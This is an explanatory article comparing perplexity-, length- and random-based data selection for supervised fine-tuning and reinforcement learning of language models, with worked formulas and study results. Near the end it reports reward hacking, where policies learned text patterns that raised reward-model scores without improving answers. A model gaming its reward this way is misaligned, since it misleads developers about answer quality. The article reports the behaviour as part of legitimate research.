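# Choosing data by perplexity, by length or at random in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

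## What is selected, and by which rules, in the two kinds of training

Data selection means training a machine learning model on a chosen part of the available data instead of all of it. Developers of large language models do this mostly during fine-tuning, when they take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on a smaller, more specific set. Such sets contain near-duplicates and errors, and every item takes computing time, so a quick rule for finding the useful fifth of a dataset would be valuable. Two of the quickest rules select texts by length and by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

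Both rules come from training on fixed text, which the model learns to imitate. Developers now also fine-tune by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. A rule that picks good text to imitate will therefore not necessarily pick good material for reinforcement learning.

### Training on fixed answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

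Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a list of prompts, each with an answer that somebody has already written or collected. Training pushes down a number, the loss, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, write as

$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

averaged over the dataset. Here x is the prompt, y the stored answer and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer after that prompt. Take an answer of three tokens to which the model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the loss is the natural logarithm of 64, about 4.16. One training step adjusts the model's parameters so that this number falls and the model becomes more likely to write exactly this answer.

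The loss has no term for whether the answer is correct or helpful. Whoever picks the prompt–answer pairs (demonstrations) decides what the model will imitate.

### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and an answer it writes during training is called a rollout. In each step, the training program draws a prompt, the policy writes one or more rollouts, a scorer gives each rollout a reward, and an update makes the well-scored rollouts more probable and the badly scored ones less probable. The slightly changed policy then writes new rollouts for the next prompts.

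In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a neural network called the reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%.

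The policy does not simply chase that score. The survey gives the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where r(x, y) is the reward for rollout y on prompt x, and the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref, normally the product of SFT. The constant τ sets the price of drifting. On a single rollout the price comes down to a log-ratio: if the policy has become ten times as likely to write it as the starting model was, the penalty is τ times ln 10, or about 2.3τ. Developers pay this price because the reward model is only an approximation to human judgement, and a policy free to go anywhere can find answers that score well and please nobody.

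Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for pursuing this objective. It trains an additional network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward. The amount by which a rollout's reward exceeds or falls short of that estimate is its advantage, which sets the direction and weight of the update. PPO limits the size of each update by clipping. *IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of selecting mathematics problems, uses a clipping range of 0.2. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 when it generated a rollout. If the advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability only up to 0.24, which is 1.2 times the old value. If the advantage is negative, it rewards lowering the probability only down to 0.16.

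For problems in mathematics or programming, a program can often check the answer, and no reward model is necessary. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verdict is usually a single bit, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without the value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of rollouts, and GRPO compares them with one another:

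$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of the group's eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. As *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, inside a clipped objective like PPO's. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these silent groups.

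### Demonstrations, prompts and rollouts

"Selecting data" can therefore refer to three different acts, and papers use the same words, and sometimes the same rules, for all of them.

In SFT, a developer selects demonstrations by ranking prompt–answer pairs and keeping some of them. The model then learns to reproduce the answers in those pairs. In *Unified Data Selection*, Li and colleagues select worked solutions this way, keeping the top 20% as ranked by their own score or by length.

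Before reinforcement learning begins, researchers select only prompts, and the policy later writes all the answers itself. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, select a fifth of their pool this way. During training, they also skip prompts that look unpromising based on recent rollouts. A perplexity or length filter applied before training cannot use this information.

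Rollout selection happens within a training step, after the policy has written its answers. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) describes one method that keeps the subset of each group with the greatest variance in reward and another that filters answers by length or by reward per token. In *Unified Data Selection*, the policy writes more rollouts than the update needs, and the update uses only half of them. DAPO discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and refills the batch. Such filtering does not save the compute used to write the discarded answers, as *ThinkPrior* notes, whereas removing a prompt beforehand does. Reweighting instead gives some rollouts more influence than others without setting any weight to zero.

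The same dataset can supply both demonstrations and prompts. In a dataset of mathematics problems, for example, each line has a question and an answer. SFT raises the probability of that answer, whereas in GRPO a checker compares it with the end of each rollout and only the verdict enters the update. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) selects prompts without their answers, then obtains correct answers for the chosen prompts only, to compute rewards. RLHF does not use a stored answer even for comparison. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on questions from the forum network StackExchange. Each question had a good reference answer, but the reward came from a reward model that scored the policy's output.

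A filter may well compute its score from the stored answer. In SFT the model trains on that answer, so the score measures the text the model will learn. In reinforcement learning the policy does not imitate the stored answer, so the score can help only to the extent that it reflects something about the prompt, such as how hard the problem is for this policy.

### Perplexity, of which text?

For a text of T tokens w₁ … w_T that follows some context c, perplexity is

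$$\mathrm{PPL}(w \mid c) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid c, w_{<t})\Big),$$

the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The three-token answer from above, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, had a total of 4.16. Divided by three that is 1.386, and its exponential is 4: on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to guess among four equally likely tokens. Had the third token been a certainty, with probability 1, the perplexity would have been 2. The calculation uses the same quantity as the SFT loss, averaged over the tokens, so a high-perplexity demonstration is one on which the scoring model still has a high loss per token.

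Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. A small model may assign high perplexity to text that a larger model predicts easily, and the perplexities a policy assigns change as it is trained.

The experiments repeatedly use two rules: PPL-Top, which keeps the items of highest perplexity, and PPL-Middle, which keeps those nearest the middle of the range. Tang and colleagues treat both as conventional methods from SFT and try them on prompts for reinforcement learning. In *IRDS*, Li and colleagues score the pool with a fixed model, then keep the top 20% for PPL-Top and the 20% closest to the median for PPL-Middle, following a recipe they credit to Ankner and colleagues (2024). They also rank items by average negative log-probability, without taking the exponential that would give perplexity. This doesn't affect PPL-Top, since the order stays the same, but it can slightly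 change which items PPL-Middle keeps if "closest" refers to distance rather than rank. For example, if the median perplexity is 4, items at 2 and 8 are equally far from it on the logarithmic scale, but on the perplexity scale the item at 8 is twice as far away.

Papers differ on whether to keep high-perplexity or low-perplexity data. In their PPO experiments, Lu and colleagues use a perplexity baseline that removes the high-perplexity data, which is roughly the opposite of PPL-Top.

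The choice of text that goes into the formula matters more than any of this. It can be the prompt alone, a stored answer with the prompt as context, or an answer that the policy has just written. The resulting perplexities can disagree. A word problem in the style of a medieval chronicle that ends by asking for two plus two has a prompt with high perplexity, but its answer has low perplexity. "What is 17 × 23?" is an ordinary prompt, yet a weak model may assign a low probability to the correct answer, 391. The same model may write a wrong answer with high confidence, so its own rollout also has low perplexity even though the problem is too hard for it.

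The perplexity of the policy's own answer tends to be low if the policy writes greedily, because it always takes the most probable next token. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, therefore use a difference instead of the raw number. They let the model begin a greedy answer, compute the log-probability of those first tokens with the question in view, and subtract their log-probability with the question deleted. A large difference means that the question strongly influenced what the model wrote. The score uses the same token probabilities as perplexity, though it is not itself a perplexity, and it can be computed without a stored answer or a check of whether the model was right.

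Papers do not always make clear which text they scored. Lu and colleagues name the scoring model for their perplexity filter, LLaMA-2-7B, but do not say whether it scored the question, the reference answer or both. *IRDS* states that it scores the answer given the problem, but is less clear about where the answer comes from. Li and colleagues write that methods needing an answer used "the provided answer or a single generated response", and a few lines later that the scores on their training set, DeepScaleR, come from the provided problem–answer pairs. For each problem, DeepScaleR stores a single string for the checker to match. If that string is a bare number, its perplexity depends on a few tokens and has little to do with the reasoning that leads to it.

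The paper's table of compute use makes it less clear which text the length rule measured. It lists 46.3 GPU-hours for the length rule on about 40,000 problems. Counting the tokens in stored text needs no GPU, so the figure probably covers generating answers, either because the rule counted tokens in those answers or because the table includes the GPU time for a shared set of rollouts in every method's total.

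### Length, and the random subset

The length rule keeps the items with the most tokens, and it has the same ambiguity in a milder form. *IRDS* counts the tokens of the problem and answer together, so on a dataset with very short stored answers the rule in effect selects long questions. For SFT, *Unified Data Selection* ranks worked solutions by token count, and the longest of those are mostly long chains of reasoning. In its reinforcement learning experiments, "Length" means keeping the longest correct rollouts, which selects among the policy's own answers and not among prompts. A result for one of these versions can't be assumed to hold for the others.

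Each selection rule needs to be compared with a random subset of the same size, trained in the same way. Comparing it only with the full dataset is not enough, because the selected subset differs from the full set in size as well as content. If training runs for a fixed number of passes over the data, the model gets fewer updates on the smaller set; if it runs for a fixed number of updates, the model sees each item more often. Either difference could raise or lower the final score, regardless of which items the rule selected. A subset drawn uniformly at random has, on average, the same mix of topics and difficulty as the full set, so the difference between its score and the selected subset's score is the effect of the rule, plus chance.

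Chance can have a large effect on results. Jiang and colleagues train on subsets as small as seven problems, where one lucky or unlucky pick is a seventh of the data, and they repeat each training run with four random seeds. The choice of individual problems matters less in the 20% subset in *IRDS*, which has 8,062 problems, but training is still random because the policy samples its rollouts. A gap of about a point between a rule and a single random run is therefore weak evidence on its own that the rule made a difference.

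Random selection also takes almost no compute. *IRDS* puts it at under a second, against 47.6 GPU-hours for either perplexity rule (on the generous accounting just described). A rule that only matches the random subset is therefore worse than random selection, because it uses more compute for the same result.

### What it would mean for a rule to transfer

A rule's gain is the score of a model trained on the subset the rule selects minus the score of a model trained on a random subset of equal size. Each rule has one gain for SFT and another for reinforcement learning. In the strict sense, a rule transfers if its gain is positive in SFT and stays positive when the rule picks prompts from the same pool for reinforcement learning.

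A rule can fail to transfer from SFT to reinforcement learning in different ways. Suppose a rule gains five points over random selection in SFT. If it gains two in reinforcement learning, it still helps, though less than before, and a developer with a scorer that takes little compute might reasonably keep using it. If it gains nothing, the effort is wasted but training is no worse. If it loses two points, it has steered training towards worse prompts than random selection would have picked. Reporting only that a rule "does not work" for reinforcement learning could mean any of these, and the practical advice differs for each.

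Experiments with reinforcement learning alone can show whether a selection rule helps or harms there. Showing that it helps less than in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also requires measuring its gain in SFT, ideally with the same model and data. Even then, the two gains are not strictly comparable, because a model that already answers most test questions has less room to improve than one that answers few. A gain near zero from one or two runs may also only mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

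The definition also takes something for granted, namely that the rule had a gain in SFT to begin with.

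## How well the rules work in supervised fine-tuning

Selecting data by length or perplexity can beat a random subset in SFT, but not reliably, and the result depends heavily on the task the model is then used for. Training on the longest answers tends to improve small chat models, at least when language models grade them, but it can seriously harm performance in mathematics and medicine. There is less evidence on perplexity, and it is more contradictory. The perplexity rules were also not originally developed for fine-tuning.

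### Perplexity filters began with pretraining data

In pretraining, before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Raw web text is full of menus, spam and garbled tables. A model that has learned ordinary prose predicts such text badly, so high perplexity is an easily computed warning sign. Laurençon and colleagues (2022) used a perplexity filter on pretraining data. Marion and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More*, and Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, later studied how much pretraining text a developer can prune this way. Papers on reinforcement learning that call PPL-Top and PPL-Middle SFT methods therefore leave out the earlier use of perplexity to filter pretraining data.

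Demonstrations tend to contain less low-quality text than web pages, so high perplexity in a fine-tuning set may indicate an unusual or difficult answer rather than the broken text it would indicate in web data.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested both rules on fine-tuning data. They trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on between 2.5% and 100% of a mixed pool of instructions. They used PPL-Middle for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and PPL-Top for BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks. They compared these rules with random selection, LESS, which compares training gradients, and two lightweight retrieval methods, which look for training texts that resemble examples of the target task. With equal amounts of training, LESS did best and perplexity came closest to it.

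That ranking changed when Yin and Rush included the compute each method used for scoring. They treat a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass, so training on an item takes as much compute as three forward passes, while computing its perplexity takes one. If a developer scores a whole pool with a model the size of the one in training, then trains on a fifth of it, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 forward passes per item in the pool. With the same compute, the developer could have trained on a random 53% of the pool without scoring.

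In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the data. When the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, the light retrieval methods gave better results than perplexity for the same total compute. At 70 billion, perplexity and LESS did better than the retrieval methods. Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity selection is worth the compute it uses once the trained model is about five times the size of the scoring model. A developer training a general-purpose model still has to decide which part of the perplexity range to keep, and one paper used different parts for two benchmarks.

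### The thousand longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a crude length rule, which was to keep the 1,000 demonstrations with the longest answers and discard the rest. They based the rule on two observations. LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000 demonstrations that produces good chat models, has much longer answers than Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations that an OpenAI model generated. Models also tend to write longer answers after RLHF.

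"Long Is More for Alignment" reports results for fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. GPT-4 compared their answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on Alpaca's longest answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model and lost 28.3%. It also beat a model trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on the 1,000 demonstrations that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated highest. Most of the longest answers had a rating of only 3.5 out of 5.

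The margins were far smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. The longest-answers model won 3.16% of comparisons, while the models trained on full Alpaca and on LIMA each won 2.74%. With the larger Llama-2-13B, LIMA did better than the longest answers, winning 5.64% to their 4.80%.

These comparisons lack a random subset of 1,000. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, supplied one, using the same base model and three datasets: Alpaca, WizardLM with 70,000 instructions, and Dolly with 15,000. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and a model won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. Shen reports a winning score:

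$$\text{winning score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{test prompts}} + 1.$$

The score runs from 0, when a model loses every comparison, to 2, when it wins them all, with 1 for an even match. A model trained on the longest 1,000 Alpaca answers scored 1.46 against random selection, so its wins exceeded its losses by 46 per hundred prompts. Training on the longest 9,000 scored 1.36. On Dolly the scores were 1.28 for 1,000 answers and 1.25 for 3,000, and on WizardLM the score was 1.14. The longest answers also beat the full datasets (1.14 to 1.47), subsets that ChatGPT had rated highly (1.06 to 1.41) and subsets that Shen drew evenly from clusters of similar instructions for diversity (1.15 to 1.53). The other two selection rules were less dependable, and the diversity rule lost to random selection on Alpaca with a score of 0.89.

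The one exception was WizardLM, where the longest 1,000 answers lost to the full dataset. Shen then raised the subset to 6% of the data, about 4,200 answers, which beat the full dataset.

### Judges that favour long answers

If a judge favours long answers, a model that has learned to write them will score well whether or not its answers are better. Both 2024 papers include checks for this bias, but some of the checks are much stronger than others.

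Zhao and colleagues first prevented the competing models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the lengths roughly equal. GPT-4 and a second judge, PaLM-2, still rated the longest-answers model higher. This is a weak control, since a model that cannot stop where it normally would is likely to pad. They had a better control with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, where they could steer length through the prompt alone. The longest-answers model still won, although it averaged 184 tokens and the full-Alpaca model averaged 197. They also collected 425 preferences from people told to ignore length, and the longest-answers model won 71.0% of the comparisons with the full-Alpaca model.

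Shen read 50 comparisons that the longest-answers model had won. In four of them, GPT-4 had picked the worse answer because it was more detailed, and Shen takes this 8% as a sign that the judge is reliable. But in 33 of the 50, both answers did the job about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail helped, but two-thirds of the sampled wins depended on it. Shen also gave GPT-4 a new prompt telling it to ignore length, and 94% of the verdicts stayed the same. That could mean the judge had no length bias, or that the instruction did not remove it.

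Later versions of AlpacaEval include a statistical correction that estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. *InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares selection rules in four domains, reports these corrected win rates for models trained on 1,000 of 10,000 Alpaca demonstrations. Training on the demonstrations with the longest answers gave a win rate of 11.0%, compared with 5.4% for a random subset. So the bias toward long answers cannot explain the whole gain in chat, although none of these studies measured how much of it the bias does explain.

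On seven tests that have fixed answers and so need no judge, including MMLU and BBH, Shen's model trained on the longest answers averaged 49.9, and the model trained on a random subset averaged 47.9. Nearly half of that difference came from BBH, where the models scored 41.3 and 35.2. The base model had scored 39.6 on BBH before fine-tuning, so most of the longest-answers model's lead on that test came from avoiding the drop caused by training on random Alpaca answers.

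### Large pools and repeated random draws

Each of Shen's datasets comes from a single source and holds at most 70,000 items, whereas developers of commercial models fine-tune on hundreds of thousands or millions of demonstrations from many sources. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used two pools of that kind, OpenHermes 2.5 (over a million items) and the English part of WildChat (about 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT). They selected 10,000 items by each of six published or adapted methods, fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and tested reasoning, school mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. They also drew five separate random subsets, which most studies in this area do not do.

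Scores vary from one random draw to another. For Qwen2-7B on OpenHermes, five draws had average scores from 57.0 to 59.3. None of the six methods consistently beat random selection by more than a point, and several fell below the worst random draw.

Xia and colleagues also ran a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the scores of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-values ran from 0.30 to 0.92, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they conclude that no method is better than random. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. As they describe it, it compares scores across different benchmarks, and a single model's scores range from the thirties on instruction following to the eighties on school mathematics. A method that added two points everywhere would barely change the ranking, so the five random averages are better evidence.

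One of the six methods closely resembles PPL-Top. It keeps the items whose tokens have the highest total, rather than average, negative log-probability, so it also favours long answers. On OpenHermes it scored 4.1 points below the random average for Qwen2 and 5.4 points below for Llama3. On WildChat it scored 1.2 and 0.7 points above. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where Qwen2 dropped to 55, while it scored more than 81 with every random subset. The mathematics score returned to 81 when Xia and colleagues grouped similar instructions into clusters and took the top scorers within each cluster, so the raw rule had probably skewed the mix of topics.

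Xia and colleagues then tried selecting by token length, again within clusters. With Llama3-8B this scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, beating the best of the five random draws by 2.2 and 1.2 points. With Qwen2-7B it scored 58.2 and 58.6; one tied with the random average and the other was about half a point below it. Based on these results, they recommend selecting by length, particularly for weaker base models. Their significance tests do not cover selection by length, and the random subsets had no clustering step, so part of the gain could come from the clusters. That part is probably small, because a random draw already keeps roughly the original mix of topics.

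Two studies from 2026 again tested the rules on larger pools. Su and colleagues included Superfiltering, which uses a small model to compare how predictable an answer is with and without its instruction. In a pool of 10,000 chat demonstrations, it scored 7.35 against 3.81 for random selection. It lost this advantage in a pool of 52,000, as Xia and colleagues would have predicted, scoring 6.61 against 7.20 for random selection.

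Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model from the Ling 2.0 family of language models on data selected from the two million demonstrations released with it. They averaged each result over five runs. With 70,000 selected items (3.5% of the data), random selection averaged 82.6 on four benchmarks, a perplexity rule that draws from the 30th to the 60th percentile averaged 81.9, and the length rule averaged 74.2. With 100,000 items, the averages were 82.6, 82.5 and 74.5. Training on all two million gave 83.3, so a rule would need to beat random selection by only 0.7 points to match it.

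Selecting by length did much worse than random selection here. Most of the gap comes from BBH, where the score fell from 78.4 with random selection to 57.7. Shu and colleagues do not explain the drop, but one possible cause is truncation. They give a limit of 2,048 tokens for these experiments. If that limit applied to the training text as well as to the model that encodes text for their own method, many of the longest answers would have been cut off, and the model would have been trained on long arguments without their conclusions.

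### Which rule wins in which domain

Su and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. In each domain they started with 10,000 demonstrations and kept a tenth of them, or a fifth for programming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and Llama3-8B for the other domains. The figures are averages over the benchmarks in each domain, and the chat scores are low because the tests compare these small models with much stronger ones.

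| Subset | Mathematics | Chat | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 27.0 | 5.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.7 | 4.9 | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.8 | 5.6 | 50.5 | 39.7 |
| Longest answers | 18.8 | 7.0 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Longest instructions | 24.5 | 3.8 | 50.6 | 41.0 |
| Long instruction, short answer | 22.2 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 42.5 |
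| Short instruction, long answer | 23.3 | 6.1 | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| All 10,000 | 27.1 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 43.0 |

No perplexity rule is best in every domain. In mathematics, low-perplexity data gives the best results. In medicine, high-perplexity data is best, narrowly ahead of low-perplexity data, and in programming, mid-perplexity data is best by half a point. In chat, low- and high-perplexity data score almost the same, and all three perplexity rules beat random selection. PPL-Top, which *IRDS* later applies to mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, scores three points below random selection in supervised fine-tuning on mathematics.

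Results differ more between domains when data is chosen by length. Training on the longest answers is the best choice in the table for chat and matches the full dataset in programming. It lowers scores by seven points in mathematics and nearly eight in medicine, where the tests are multiple-choice and the better subsets pair long questions with short answers.

Some of these differences are surely noise. The table has one row for random selection, and Xia and colleagues found that random subsets ten times as large differed from one another by two points. Low perplexity's 1.2-point lead in mathematics is within that range, as are all the differences between the perplexity rules and random selection in programming. Oddly, both ends of the perplexity range also beat random selection in medicine, while the middle loses by more than four points. The length rule's seven-point losses are much harder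 to attribute to chance.

### Explanations for the gains and losses

Shen argues that selecting by length works because SFT mostly teaches style. This builds on the LIMA paper's hypothesis that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and learns only how to present an answer in fine-tuning. On this view, a model learns little from a demonstration that Paris is the capital of France, but a long, structured reply shows it how a helpful assistant writes. The make-up of the subset fits this explanation, since 70% of the instructions behind Alpaca's thousand longest answers ask the model to write, generate, create or compose something. Such a subset is good practice for open-ended chat, but there is no obvious reason it should help with a medical exam.

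A simpler explanation is that longer answers give the model more text to learn from. A thousand answers of 400 tokens contain 400,000 tokens, while a thousand answers of 60 tokens contain 60,000, so a random subset with the same number of tokens would be a stricter baseline for the length rule than one with the same number of items. Yin and Rush set their budgets in tokens for this or a similar reason. But quantity can't fully explain the results. Full Alpaca contains many times more text than its thousand longest answers, yet training on it gave worse results. LIMA also did worse than that subset, although its answers are on average more than twice as long. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers are also harder to memorise, so the model has to learn how they are written.

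The usual explanation for perplexity filtering, carried over from pretraining, is that it removes text nobody would want a model to learn. Su and colleagues offer indirect support. Their method first trains a trial model on a small random sample, then discards the tenth of the pool whose loss rose most relative to the base model and the tenth whose loss fell most. Without this step, their average score was 2.6 points lower in mathematics and 5.6 points lower in medicine. The step removed a faulty item that asks for the longest palindrome in a sentence that contains none and gives "a palindrome" as the answer. It also removed an item that asks for the antonym of "early" and correctly answers "late".

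The second example also shows a weakness of perplexity as an average. Over one or two tokens it can take extreme values, whereas in a long answer the many easy tokens offset the hard ones. Xia and colleagues saw this effect in a related method that ranks answers by a ratio of two such averages, which picked instructions from OpenHermes that averaged only 42 tokens. Keeping the examples with the highest perplexity may therefore amount to keeping short answers, which is close to the opposite of the length rule. That would help to explain why high perplexity does well in medicine, where short answers work better, but not why both high perplexity and long answers do worse in mathematics.

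Mathematics matters most for what follows because GRPO is mainly tested on it. In the SFT experiments of Su and colleagues on mathematics, PPL-Middle tied with random selection, PPL-Top did worse than random selection, and choosing the longest answers did worst of all. These results come from one model and one pool of 10,000 problems, but they suggest that the rules have no advantage over random selection in SFT on mathematics. If the same rules also fail to beat random selection when they choose mathematics problems for GRPO, the change in training method need not be the reason.

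## Experiments with PPO and a learned reward model

There is little direct evidence on perplexity and length filters under PPO. Of six studies from 2024 to 2026 that select data for PPO, only one tried a perplexity filter on prompts, and its text gives no result for that filter. None tried a length filter. Four compare their methods with random removal, and all six test selection rules that use the reward model or the policy's own updates. Their results give a fairly good idea of which prompts and rollouts do harm in PPO, but a score computed from stored text may well miss them.

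### Prompts that the reward model misjudges

Lu and colleagues, who ran the study with the perplexity filter, wanted to know why RLHF stops improving. They made ten policies of increasing quality by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on up to 10,000 StackExchange demonstrations, and trained ten reward models on up to 100,000 preference pairs. They ran PPO with each combination of policy and reward model, then had GPT-4 grade the resulting models' answers to 1,000 test questions from 1 to 10. Better policies and better reward models led to better grades, but only up to a point.

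When Lu and colleagues tested the two parts separately, the reward models could tell good stored answers from poor ones, and the policies wrote good answers to the questions meant for PPO. But the reward models were less reliable when scoring the policies' answers. For 1,000 questions, Lu and colleagues collected answers from two policies of different quality and asked people with expertise in computer science which answer was better. The best reward model's choices differed from theirs about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The abstract gives the mismatch as 35%, but an appendix reports 60.5% agreement, which fits the higher figure. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters matched people's choices no more often. Some of the mismatch may come from close pairs on which people would also disagree with one another.

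Lu and colleagues then removed the questions on which the reward model and the people disagreed and repeated PPO. The grades rose by a statistically significant amount. Since this method needs a human judgement for every question, they designed an automatic substitute called SEAM. In the notation used earlier, with y* for the good reference answer that comes with question x, it is

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_i \mid x)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \max\{\,r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^*),\; 0\,\}.$$

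The calculation starts by collecting about 30 answers y_i that are worse than the reference. If the reward model scores one of these answers higher than the reference, the error is the difference between the two scores. Otherwise the error is zero. The calculation then multiplies each error by the probability that the policy would write that answer, and adds up the results. For example, if the reference scores 2.0 and a worse answer scores 3.5, the error is 1.5. If the policy writes that answer with probability 0.1, it adds 0.15 to the sum. If the policy would almost never write it, it adds almost nothing, because the error will rarely come up in training.

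Three versions of SEAM differ in where the worse answers come from. One uses good answers to similar questions, one uses poor answers written by GPT-4, and one uses automated attacks to alter text until the reward model scores it wrongly. The attacks produce such garbled text that the policy gives it an average log-probability of about −9 or lower, compared with −1.81 and −3.07 for the other two sources.

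In the practical version of the formula, Lu and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length. This makes SEAM negative, and they remove the questions with the lowest scores. If they simply substitute the log-probability for the probability in the sum, a larger error lowers the score, as it should, but so does a less likely answer. An error of 1.5 contributes −1.5 when the average log-probability is −1 and −4.5 when it is −3. The filter would therefore tend to remove questions whose bad answers the policy rarely writes, which is the reverse of the definition's purpose. The paper does not explain how it avoids this.

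Lu and colleagues still report a 4.5% improvement over training on the full set when they used each version of the SEAM score to remove 20% of the PPO questions. An improvement of that size would raise a GPT-4 grade from 5 out of 10 to about 5.2. The version with GPT-4's poor answers did best, and the version with automated attacks did worst. GPT-4 also graded the final models, so its preferences could have influenced both the choice of questions and the results. In a separate test with the best policy and reward model, grades rose until about 40% of the questions had been removed and then fell.

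Removing a random 20% of the questions made no statistically significant difference, so the gain from SEAM did not come from having fewer questions. The paper's text includes no score for the perplexity filter, which removed high-perplexity questions, and no comparison with random removal, so the text alone doesn't show whether perplexity filtering helps or fails under PPO.

This design would also have made a modest effect of perplexity hard to see. If a perplexity filter and a random draw each keep 80% of the questions, on average 80% of the perplexity-filtered set is also in the random set. PPL-Top and PPL-Middle usually keep only a fifth of the pool, so the average overlap with an independent random draw of the same size would be 20%.

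### Five million more prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. They had one million prompts and collected five million more (six million in one caption), mainly for mathematics, programming, instruction following and creative writing. The additional prompts brought no gain. After PPO, the smaller model scored 37.7 on their test set both with all the prompts and with only the original million. In the run with all the prompts, test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

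To find out why, Shen and colleagues looked at the rewards. Much of the reward came from a generative reward model, a language model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct solution. For creative writing and other open tasks, an ordinary reward model picks the best of several answers from the SFT model as the reference.

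About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward model preferred the policy's answer to the reference. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were reward hacking, in which the policy had learned patterns of text that raised its score without improving the answer. These answers were worse than the references. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

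The selection rule, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the 10% of new prompts on which the smaller model's answers receive the lowest rewards, and adds them to the original million prompts for a new PPO run. It normalises the rewards within each domain before ranking them. If creative-writing answers averaged 0.8 and mathematics answers 0.6, a single cut-off would select mostly mathematics prompts, whereas normalised rewards let both domains contribute their hardest prompts.

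On the larger model, Pre-PPO alone raised the overall score on a harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Some of the gains listed for individual skills do not match the scores next to them, but the overall gain does. Shen and colleagues had chosen the prompts with the smaller model, so the selection carried over to a model six times as large. On the smaller model, Pre-PPO and ordinary PPO performed equally well for the first 2,000 steps. After that, ordinary PPO stopped improving, while Pre-PPO kept improving until step 4,000.

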